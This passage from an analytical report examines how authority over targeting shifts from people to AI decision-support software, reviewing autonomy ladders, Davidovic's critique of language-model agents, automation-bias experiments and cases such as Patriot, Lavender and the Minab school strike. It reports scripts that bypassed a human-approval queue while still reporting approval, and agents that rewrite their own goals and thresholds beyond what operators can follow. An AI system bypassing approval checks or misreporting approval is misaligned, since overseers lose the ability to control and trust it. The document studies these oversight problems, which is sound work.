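Software teams face a related decision about how much an AI agent may do to their systems without asking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an "autonomy ladder", in which a team widens the agent's authority one step at a time, separately for each class of action. The team keeps separate records of how the agent handles restarting a service and deleting a branch of code, because hundreds of successful restarts are no evidence that it deletes branches safely.

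For each class, the team counts every proposal that people reviewed, including those they rejected or allowed to time out. It then calculates the share they approved, the share they approved without changes and the share they changed. The share approved without changes can be much lower than the total share approved. If a reviewer corrects the target of every database query before approving it, the approval rate is 100%, but an agent acting alone would have queried the wrong target every time.

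The book cites a practitioner's suggestion that the agent move up a step when about 95% of approvals are unmodified, but notes that no measurement supports the number. It recommends that the team decide how large an increase in failures would be unacceptable, then collect enough cases to detect it. Nine approvals out of ten and 90 out of 100 are both 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 56% to 100% in the first case and 82% to 95% in the second. If the team changes the model, it has to reconsider whether the old record still applies. Irreversible actions with serious consequences remain below a permanent "approval floor", where a person must authorise them however good the record is.

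An army could borrow most of this approach. It might treat four kinds of decision as separate classes: sending a drone back for a second look, merging duplicate tracks, reordering the queue and dropping an object from it. It might also rule out delegating strikes to the software, and the statistics support that exclusion. To be 95% confident that the software fails in fewer than one case in 1,000, an army would need about 3,000 consecutive cases without a failure. Drone retasking might reach that number within weeks, but very few armies will ever have 3,000 comparable strikes in which somebody has independently established what the target was.

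The ladder counts unmodified approvals as evidence that the agent deserves more authority, which is a serious weakness in targeting. If operators stop checking, unmodified approvals rise, and the unannounced shift in authority becomes the justification for an official one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes tracking later outcomes as a safeguard, so that a team would not promote an agent whose approvals and reversals were both rising. A targeting cell often lacks those outcomes, but it could instead use another of the book's checks, in which reviewers predict what an action will affect and find the evidence for it before they see the answer.

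Withholding approval also has to stop the action. The book describes a queue that its author built to hold actions for human approval. An audit found that some scripts bypassed the queue when a component was missing, even though the system could still report an approval. The test for the last row of the table is therefore a drill in which somebody withholds approval.

### Davidovic on initiative and interpretation

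In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that with some software, no approval step can restore human judgment. The "kill chain" is the sequence from detection to strike. Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, focuses on agents built on large language models that combine drone video, intercepted signals and written reports into a single picture. A commander might tell such an agent in plain language that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and ask it to find out which. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far armies have got with such agents. She says there is no public evidence that her main example, Anduril's battle-management system Lattice, is built on a language model.

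She identifies four features that make these agents useful:

- Initiative: the agent can task another sensor or change its method, and it decides when to ask a person.
- Interpretation: it decides what ambiguous reports and instructions mean. If a drone shows four vehicles and an intercept mentions fuel for more, it may treat the discrepancy as a clue.
- Goal-directed behaviour: it breaks an order into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes.
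- Dynamic memory: it uses past cases to judge new ones. If it recalls that tree shade changed a vehicle's colour last time, it may accept a lower confidence score this time.

Each feature also moves a judgment from people to software. Davidovic's minimum standard for human control is that human judgment must be a key part of the explanation for why one target was hit and another wasn't. She argues that the main explanation is usually how somebody selected and combined the data. If an AI agent did that, a person's approval at the end is not a key part of the explanation, so the standard is not met.

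One objection is that people exercised judgment earlier, when they designed and tested the agent. Davidovic accepts that people needn't make every decision. But because the agent keeps rewriting its own goals, she thinks neither the developer's intention nor the commander's will explain a particular outcome. Another objection is that people could supervise the agent as it works. She replies that it does too much, too unpredictably, for anyone to follow without a second AI to watch it, and that a person supervising the second AI is judging whether it works properly rather than judging the target.

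Davidovic uses an analogy to answer the most obvious objection, that a human still makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that somebody resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person. We would explain the mistake by what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

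The analogy is persuasive for a commander who sees only the agent's summary, but less so for one who can open the file, because a prosecutor who could have watched the video, and had time to, would share the blame. Human staff officers have always selected information for commanders, so selection alone can't make a commander's judgment meaningless. Davidovic can fairly reply that those officers were people exercising judgment, and that somebody could question them about what they had left out.

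Her claim that the risk probably can't be mitigated is weaker. She argues that even if engineers write fixed rules for when to consult a person, a language model will interpret the rules. Yet she also recommends building parts of the controlling software that no language model interprets. If engineers can do that, they can require the agent to call a person whenever two sources conflict, or to list every report it discarded, and people would regain some of the initiative. Her conclusion therefore follows for an agent that chooses its own evidence and thresholds and shows people only the result, but not for every use of a language model to combine data.

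Davidovic rejects a ban on such agents for these tasks as unrealistic. She would rather armies stopped treating human judgment as the main safeguard, developed better tests, and limited how far human judgment may be from the outcome. The measures by stage are one way to set such a limit. For example, an army could require a person to examine the original source of at least one piece of evidence for every target.

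An earlier article, *What's Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?* (Davidovic, 2022), describes one way authority can shift before a system is fielded. Testers evaluate the software together with its operators, and if the operators reject correct recommendations, developers change the display. Davidovic imagines operators who distrust the software whenever a legitimate target stands next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. Developers remove the misleading detail, and the operators then correctly accept the recommendation. The veto rate falls and accuracy improves, but if a real school bus is there one day, the operators may no longer have the detail that would have made them hesitate.

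### Extending meaningful human control to decision support

Davidovic relies partly on a draft from UN talks that calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". That draft concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so it doesn't obviously apply to software that only informs a human decision. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that the same standard should apply to decision support. They start from a 2021 position paper on autonomous weapons by the International Committee of the Red Cross and adapt it into a requirement they label MHC_2. Decision-makers must be able to:

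- assess whether what the software claims to have perceived is true;
- form considered and well-informed judgments about its recommendations;
- evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on them;
- filter its information and advice.

Lack of time is the main threat to these abilities, and Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two causes. One is that time can be inherently scarce, as in nuclear early warning, where a missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Some people hope that AI will give leaders more time to think by detecting launches sooner, which would work only if it saved more time than it took to verify the warning. Somebody has to verify it because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. If the software saves four minutes and verification takes five, leaders have one minute less than before.

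Superiors can also induce a scarcity of time by expecting people to keep up with the machine. Amoroso and colleagues cite press reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza, in which a source said that officers were judged by how many targets they produced. The distinction is useful when measuring a shift in authority because the remedies differ. If operators have 20 seconds per target because a missile is on its way, better software or earlier warning might help. If they have 20 seconds because of a production quota, a commander can give them more time by withdrawing the quota. A log should therefore record the time spent on each case, any quota or deadline in force, and who set it.

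Amoroso and colleagues propose to meet the requirement through design, command and training. Displays should slow people down at high-stakes decisions and flag cases where they are likely to over-rely on the software. Commanders should define who is responsible for what at each stage. Training should teach operators to be sceptical of the system as well as how to use it. Amoroso and colleagues would like a treaty to require all this but think national doctrine and manuals are more realistic for now.

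MHC_2 sets no passing scores, so it isn't yet a test. Its last item is more demanding than it sounds, because people can't properly filter a list if they see only what the software kept. A system would need to show them at least a sample of what it discarded. Davidovic would probably say that nobody could review enough of the discarded material when a language-model agent does the sorting. Researchers could test that by hiding relevant reports among the discarded ones and counting how many the reviewers find.

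### The National Defense University model

In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano propose a model that they call Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. It starts from five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the system does | Human role | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Direct decision-maker | Interpret and validate the output |
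| 2, advisory | Prioritises and shapes options | Main authority, with structured reliance on AI | Question its assumptions and logic |
| 3, supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Oversees and intervenes | Use set intervention points and enforced reviews |
| 4, conditional | Selects and executes within defined missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
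| 5, high | Acts on its own in complex settings | Strategic oversight, away from the action | Set doctrine and validate before deployment |

Most targeting software in this report would be at level 1 or 2. Annett and Giordano associate level 2 with framing effects, which shape what people perceive before they deliberate. They also argue that the risk rises when people engage less and responsibility becomes diffuse, and that more autonomy doesn't raise it by itself.

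SYNTHComm would let commanders adjust the level of human involvement to the mission and the risk. High-risk situations call for deeper human involvement, while time-sensitive ones may use more autonomy with safeguards. SYNTHComm also includes mandatory human checkpoints at defined thresholds, outputs people can understand, and decision logs others can audit.

The model gives no rule for whether risk or urgency takes priority when a target is both high-risk and time-sensitive, such as a launcher about to leave a crowded street. It also gives no values for its thresholds, and it uses one level to describe the whole system. In the invented headquarters, people make the decisions directly in both January and June, so an inspector might assign level 1 or 2 in both months and miss the shift in searching, ranking and framing. The model would be more useful if commanders assigned a level to each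 stage.

### Is control mainly a matter of design?

In *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, Santoro (2026) takes almost the opposite view of where human judgment belongs. The management professor argues that last-minute human overrides are least reliable in war, where people are rushed and stressed and can't take back a strike. Hepworth and colleagues would also have a commander set the limits before a mission, but Santoro places the most important decision even earlier, in the system's design.

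Santoro gives the example of a report that links a threat to a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so soldiers have to judge from movement, timing and location. Santoro disputes the common claim that no machine could do this. He argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. Either way, somebody has to balance missed threats against false identifications. He thinks the people who set doctrine and rules of engagement should make this choice in advance.

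A hypothetical example shows the strength of this argument. Suppose 1,000 white vans pass a checkpoint and ten carry explosives. With a sensitive setting, the software flags nine of the ten but also about 50 harmless vans. With a strict setting, it flags six of the ten and about five harmless vans. The strict setting therefore flags about 45 fewer harmless vans but misses three more that carry explosives. Choosing between the settings is a grave political and moral decision. It would be wrong to leave it to whichever sergeant is on duty, and an equally careful sergeant on the next shift might choose differently.

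The design can still fail when circumstances change in ways its designers didn't foresee. Suppose a bombardment begins and ten times as many families flee in white vans. On the sensitive setting, the software now flags about 500 harmless vans instead of 50. Its error rates are still the ones the designers approved, but they approved them for a quiet road, and nobody has decided that flagging 500 harmless vans is acceptable.

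Santoro anticipates the objection that combat is too novel for any model, and asks why one exhausted operator would do better than a model trained on extensive data. This is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that human intuition will succeed where the model fails, but it shows only that both may fail. When both are unreliable, the best decision is often to hold fire. Designers can write that into the rules, provided the software can detect that a situation is unfamiliar. The Air Force target recogniser could not have detected this from its own confidence, which stayed high after the change of sensor.

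Operators may also have information that the software lacks. For example, an aid organisation might have phoned that morning to say that its white vans would use the road. Santoro's criticism concerns an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses". It is largely convincing in that case, but it doesn't count against a veto by someone with an independent source. Armies that want vetoes to be useful should therefore give reviewers information from sources other than the software.

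Santoro would still have people monitor the system as a whole during operations, with technical help, and step in if its pattern of engagements drifts or its outputs look abnormal. This could catch a failure that no single case reveals. But a pattern takes several cases to appear, and in targeting those cases may be strikes, whereas a veto can stop the first one. People's performance at watching machines for failures also declined so quickly that engineers turned to adaptive automation, so armies would have to test whether Santoro's monitors stay alert.

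Santoro's argument works best for software that keeps the balance its designers chose. The Aegis ship-defence system, which Davidovic discussed in 2022, is a reasonable example. Commanders choose among preset "doctrines" that give it more or less autonomy against different kinds of threat, so their decision shapes what it does later. An agent that lowers its own confidence threshold because of something stored in its memory would not preserve such a decision. Richard and colleagues warn that agents with memory may have no fixed baseline, which is a problem for Santoro's view as well as for testers.

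If armies rely on control by design, they need records of the design decisions. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls for states to document what operators, commanders and legal advisers decide throughout a system's life, in a form that independent reviewers can use. For the white vans, the record would have to state who chose the setting, how many missed bombs and flagged innocent vans they accepted, what traffic they assumed, and who could change the setting. An inspector could then tell whether a commander or a software update had raised the number of innocent vans flagged from five to 50.

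## Do people refuse bad recommendations when they are tested?

Santoro argues that last-minute human overrides are least reliable in war. Strike records rarely show whether he is right, but experimenters can deliberately include some bad recommendations and count how many people refuse them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public from nine countries, none older than 25. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy by checking its wings and tail against a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In about nine out of ten rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer.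 The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

The cadets changed their answer after 14% of recommendations and the public after 23%. Elsewhere the paper gives 6.5% and 11.6%, perhaps because those figures include only some of the changes, but the cadets' rate is much lower in both sets of figures.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture. Cadets switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

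West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and working with AI. Kahn and colleagues think this training probably explains the difference between the cadets and the public, but say they can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of exposure to AI tools. The cadets were also volunteers, about 45% of those invited, and were better at the task in practice (77% correct, against 52%). In the adjusted comparison, neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, so it is unclear what made the cadets different. A better test of the training would be to give it to a random half of a class and compare the two halves.

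### Refusing good advice

The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject sound advice from a machine in favour of human judgment. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes it as a reaction to seeing an AI make mistakes, even when the AI outperforms people on average. Algorithm aversion can be as deadly as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the crew had rejected the ship's correct identification of the airliner as civilian.

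Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the public's, which would make it far more common than automation bias. But these figures appear to include many rounds in which the participant agreed with the AI. The AI should have been right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers class 229 of those, nearly nine in ten, as aversion. They count advice as followed only if the participant switched to match it, so a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer seems to count as averse. Given how well the cadets did in practice, this must have happened often, so they probably refused good advice much less often than 44.4% suggests. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

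### Two earlier experiments

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024), an earlier study of about 9,000 adults that used the same aircraft task. Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. The predicted rate of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgment among those who know a lot.

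The main weakness is that the 23% includes changes from wrong answers to right ones. A person who changes an answer less often may be more discerning, or just more stubborn. The West Point study improved on this by separating right advice from wrong.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

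When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3% in the second (423 people). In the second experiment, 65.0% of first answers were right, but only 41.3% were right after the robot disagreed, which is worse than chance. The robot disagreed regardless of whether the first answer was right, and about two-thirds of first answers were, so most of its disagreements were mistaken.

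The robot's appearance had little effect. In the second experiment, participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed by text. They were somewhat less willing to reverse identifications of civilians than of enemies.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble military target identification, and their participants were civilians. The study also had no human adviser for comparison. People who can't remember a symbol might defer just as much to a stranger, so the results show that participants trusted a useless adviser, but not that they trusted it because it was a machine.

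### Soldiers and cadets with AI advisers

A later study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

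The Israeli result is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers trust software more than people, but weaker evidence that they refuse wrong targets. If officers approved 60 of 100 wrong recommendations from human analysts and 50 of the same 100 from software, they would trust the software less but still approve half of its mistakes. The result is therefore compatible with that of the robot experiment, which measured how often people gave way to bad advice.

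A smaller experiment, reported in *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), found no difference between human and machine advisers. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command simulation, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then considered a hypothetical war in which 6 million soldiers would die if every civilian were saved and 4 million civilians would die if every soldier were saved, with three compromises in between.

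When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with the human adviser changed their answer. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. About a third of all the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than at the start.

Every cadet received the two pieces of advice in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may reflect second thoughts. A change also can't count as an error, because the dilemma has no agreed right answer. Still, the robot was as persuasive as the human, even though several cadets said they distrusted it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." An army therefore shouldn't rely on questionnaires about trust to predict what its officers will do.

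The rates from these experiments look very different partly because they have different denominators.

| Experiment | What the rate counts | Rate | Could participants check the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Wrong AI advice that led to a switch, easier rounds | 8% | Yes, against the picture and guide |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | The same | 18% | Yes |
| Horowitz and Kahn | All advice followed by a change of answer | 23% | Only in the easier rounds |
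| Holbrook and colleagues | Disagreements that led to a reversal | 58% and 67% | No, the symbol had gone |
| Tossell and colleagues | Cadets who moved after the first advice | 48% | No agreed right answer |

Counting only disagreements narrows the gap. In the aircraft task, random advice contradicts people about half the time, however good they are, so a 23% rate over all advice means that they gave way in at most about 46% of disagreements. That is still less than in the robot experiment. Judging by the last column, this may be because people give way more when they can't check the evidence.

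### What makes people refuse more or less often?

In the nine-country study, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

Workload has had even less testing in these military experiments. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the robot experiment had 12 rounds, so neither could show what happens to an officer who has already reviewed 300 targets. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Their paper is an argument based on earlier research from other settings, much of it on software development, and doesn't measure how quickly this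 would happen in a targeting cell.

Skill at the task makes people somewhat more independent. In the nine-country study, participants switched their answer on AI advice about one percentage point less often for each additional practice round they got right. In the first robot experiment, participants who stuck to their answer were initially 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who gave in. Participants were also less likely to give in when their first answer was right. But Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI too, especially slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer works in an unfamiliar language. An analyst who is good at recognising vehicles could likewise over-rely on AI when identifying buildings.

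The adviser's description also affected the cadets' answers. By the paper's lower count, they changed their answer after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser with "extensive testing and training", but only 4.6% from one still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as justified confidence in well-tested systems. In the experiment, though, both kinds of adviser were right half the time, so the description was no guide to accuracy. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the tests are relevant. If they aren't, as with the Air Force target recogniser after its change of sensor, officers who respond to the label may approve more wrong targets than officers who ignore it.

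People can also learn from results how far to trust a machine. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, researchers often reveal the right answer after each decision, and participants come to trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. In the robot experiment, participants never learned the right answers and kept deferring to random advice. Officers who approve strikes often don't learn whether the advice they received was right either.

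Explanations reduced aversion in the Israeli study and, according to its abstract, also promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. Whether this is an improvement depends on which recommendations people then approve. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and an explanation raises approvals of correct ones from 80% to 95% and of wrong ones from 30% to 45%. Officers would then approve 135 more correct recommendations and 15 more wrong ones, and some commanders would reasonably reject that trade-off even though aversion had fallen.

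Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can encourage misplaced trust, and that the best designs prompt people to verify the output themselves. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy. For the truck under the trees, a link to the original video would probably be more useful than a paragraph on why the truck looks like a launcher. To test this, researchers would need to attach explanations to wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

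Asking officers to judge a target before they see the recommendation should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer they hear. Mitchell and colleagues report that people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its decision before forming their own. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals.

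Everyone in the robot experiment made their own judgment before seeing the robot's, but they still reversed it in most cases where the two disagreed, so judging first is evidently not enough. Officers probably also need a chance to return to the evidence after they see the recommendation. *Who is controlling whom?* considers a larger change, in which a person acts and the AI does the checking. Its experiments on security decisions cast doubt on people's ability to control an AI that they can't predict.

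Experience with a biased system may also affect how people judge without it. In the three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people accepted advice from a biased AI even when it was noticeably wrong. In the third, they kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. A headquarters that uses unaided analysts as an independent check on its software would therefore do better to choose people who haven't worked with it. Analysts who have used it for months may miss the same targets or mislabel the same trucks.

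### A switched answer is not a veto

In most of these experiments, people gave an answer, received advice and could then change the answer. An operator usually sees the software's recommendation first and has to stop it. The share of cases in which people switch to a wrong answer can be much lower than the share in which their final answer matches a wrong recommendation. Suppose cadets face 100 wrong recommendations and at first identify the aircraft correctly in 77 cases, which was their success rate in practice. After seeing the advice, they switch to the wrong answer in 8 of those cases. The switching rate is 8%, but their final answer matches the wrong recommendation 31 times, because they had already made the same mistake in the other 23 cases. In the veto-rate equation, h would be 69%, not 92%.

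These 31 approvals may be an underestimate for real operators, who don't normally record their own judgment first and so may be more anchored by the recommendation. Half the advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong, and an army would be unlikely to field software that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Operators could therefore miss a rare error, such as one in 200 recommendations, more often than the experiments suggest.

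Using any of the percentages to forecast a unit's veto rate, or to set a standard for one, would be a mistake. The importance of being able to check a recommendation is more likely to carry over to military units, because an operator who can't see the evidence has little basis for disagreeing with the software, whatever the task. The experiments also don't support assuming that soldiers always defer to software or always distrust it.

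The participants in these experiments chose among options they could see. A switching experiment can't detect the effect of options the software left out. War on the Rocks (2026) treats such omissions as a separate problem from automation bias. It also argues that doctrine, the climate a commander creates and the criteria for evaluating staff determine whether people treat judgment as a duty or a source of delay.

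None of these experiments put participants under a commander who wanted more targets. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets had a weaker sense of agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even for a good cause. Refusing a software recommendation isn't normally disobedience, but it may feel like it if a superior has demanded 50 targets by morning. Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams to study the effect of procedures that tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The same method could show how many wrong targets people approve when their commander sets a quota.

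## What do records of real operations show about human approval?

Officers in real wars work under commanders who want more targets, but no armed force appears to have published how often its officers veto or escalate recommendations from its targeting software. The public record consists mostly of accident inquiries, leaks and interviews, many of which exist only because something went wrong. They rarely cover cases in which an operator refused a bad recommendation and nobody died, so they are better evidence of how human approval can fail than of how often it does.

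### Patriot in 2003

Air defence crews have worked with automatic classification for decades. The American Patriot system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and shows its crew which ones to shoot down. In one mode the crew must order each launch, and in another the battery fires unless somebody stops it. Although Patriot is a weapon rather than a decision-support system, a crew that must order each launch does much the same job as an operator who approves recommendations.

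During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

A British board of inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They could have refused to fire but had little basis for doing so. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. Their training had also focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. A task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon,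 reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

The task force also counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Two of 11 engagements were therefore mistakes, an error rate of 18% among the targets Patriot fired at. To calculate a veto rate, we would also need the number of false alarms the crews declined to fire at, which the published findings don't include. The veto rate would be 82% (50 of 61) if they declined 50, and zero if they declined none.

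In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examined in detail four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They see these losses as part of a long shift in authority. They conclude that operators moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took on more tasks, which left people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They also argue that armed forces came to accept this as normal without any government stating it as policy.

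Unlike Santoro, Bode and Watts think that control at the moment of use matters most. They set three conditions for it: operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decision instead of over-trusting it. The operators who fired on the Tornado arguably met none of these conditions. Better training would help, but Bode and Watts warn that it would not fully solve the problem.

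This evidence is limited mainly because the four systems were chosen for their failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often operators stop a mistake. A catalogue of features also doesn't record who made each decision. It is plausible that authority has shifted, but this material is not enough to quantify the shift.

In one of the four cases, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected the ship's correct identification of an airliner and killed 290 people. Counting every rejection of the software's output as a sign of human control would include this error.

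### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it processed data to identify possible junior members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that it had at one point listed as many as 37,000 men. According to +972, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then approved the list for general use.

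One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing except a "stamp of approval". The magazine reported that the check often consisted of making sure the target was a man. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes, so the number of targets alone can't explain why the officer spent so little time on each. The officers also described pressure for more targets. One defended the practice, saying a junior militant didn't justify the time and staff.

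If the sample was representative, p (the share of wrong recommendations) was about 10%. The veto rate would then depend on how officers reviewed the names. Everything in this table except the 10% is hypothetical.

| How officers review | Wrong names they refuse | Right names they refuse | Veto rate | Wrong names approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every name | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100 |
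| Refuse only women, who are 5% of the wrong names | 5% | 0% | 0.5% | 95 |
| Examine each file with care | 60% | 2% | 7.8% | 40 |
| Make no mistakes | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0 |

The officers' accounts suggest a veto rate well below 1%, in which case they approved almost all the wrong names they saw. But nobody has published a count of refusals, and these officers may have worked differently from their colleagues. A man on the list was also not necessarily attacked, and some names may have been dropped at a later step.

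The error rate is uncertain too. With a sample of 300, for example, a result of 90% has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, so between about 2,400 and 5,000 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. The check tested whether the men were linked to an armed group, which doesn't establish that a strike on them would be lawful. One of the officers told +972 that the number of names depended on the army's threshold for counting somebody as an operative. If the army lowered that threshold after the check, the 90% result no longer applied.

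The Israeli military disputes much of this. It responded that some of the claims were baseless and that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people forces could attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

Both accounts could be partly true, since the military describes what its directives require and the officers describe their own practice. If a separate analyst spent an hour on each name before or after the 20-second check, the check would matter much less. A log of who opened which files, and for how long, could settle this. It might also show a fall in referrals. Officers told The Guardian that a legal adviser used to sign off on such targets after a discussion, and that the process became much faster after the Hamas attack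 of 7 October 2023.

By the officers' account, the most important human decision may have been to approve a list known to be about 10% wrong. This resembles what Santoro recommends, because somebody accepted an error rate in advance instead of leaving each officer to decide what was acceptable. But the public doesn't know who accepted it or how much harm to civilians they expected. Officers who knew their superiors had accepted the errors also had less reason to look for them.

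The Gospel, a separate Israeli system, recommends mainly buildings and other structures as targets, and a human analyst decides whether to forward each recommendation. In the May 2021 war in Gaza, about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck (13%) reportedly came from the Gospel. This is one of the few public figures from which to estimate software's share of the search for targets. In November 2023, during the war that began that year, the military said that its target division, which uses the Gospel, had identified more than 12,000 targets. It did not say how many the software had proposed, so the statement does not show how far authority over the search had shifted since 2021.

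Even the 2021 figure is uncertain. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that the target division's "machine" had produced 100 targets a day in that war and that forces attacked half of them. That would be about 550 attacks over 11 days, not 200, though he may have been counting the whole division's output. His figure doesn't imply that humans vetoed the other half, since that half may have included targets that forces never got to.

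In its after-action report on the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, wrote that the Gospel's training data included examples of targets but not of non-targets, because the military had discarded intelligence on objects that analysts had examined and rejected. Records of those rejections would have been useful for improving the software and for studying the analysts' judgment.

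Software can also filter information before it reaches headquarters. Internal documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026 describe a system on Israeli Hermes drones that detects and classifies targets, then determines whether to relay the information to commanders or troops. Calculating its escalation rate would also require a record of the detections it did not relay.

### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) relays a Drop Site News toll of at least 156 dead, 120 of them children.

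The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed officials who took part. They told reporters that there was no single catastrophic decision. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, using its outdated classification as a Guard facility, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Officials said that Maven had cut much of the staff's work on target lists from hours to minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

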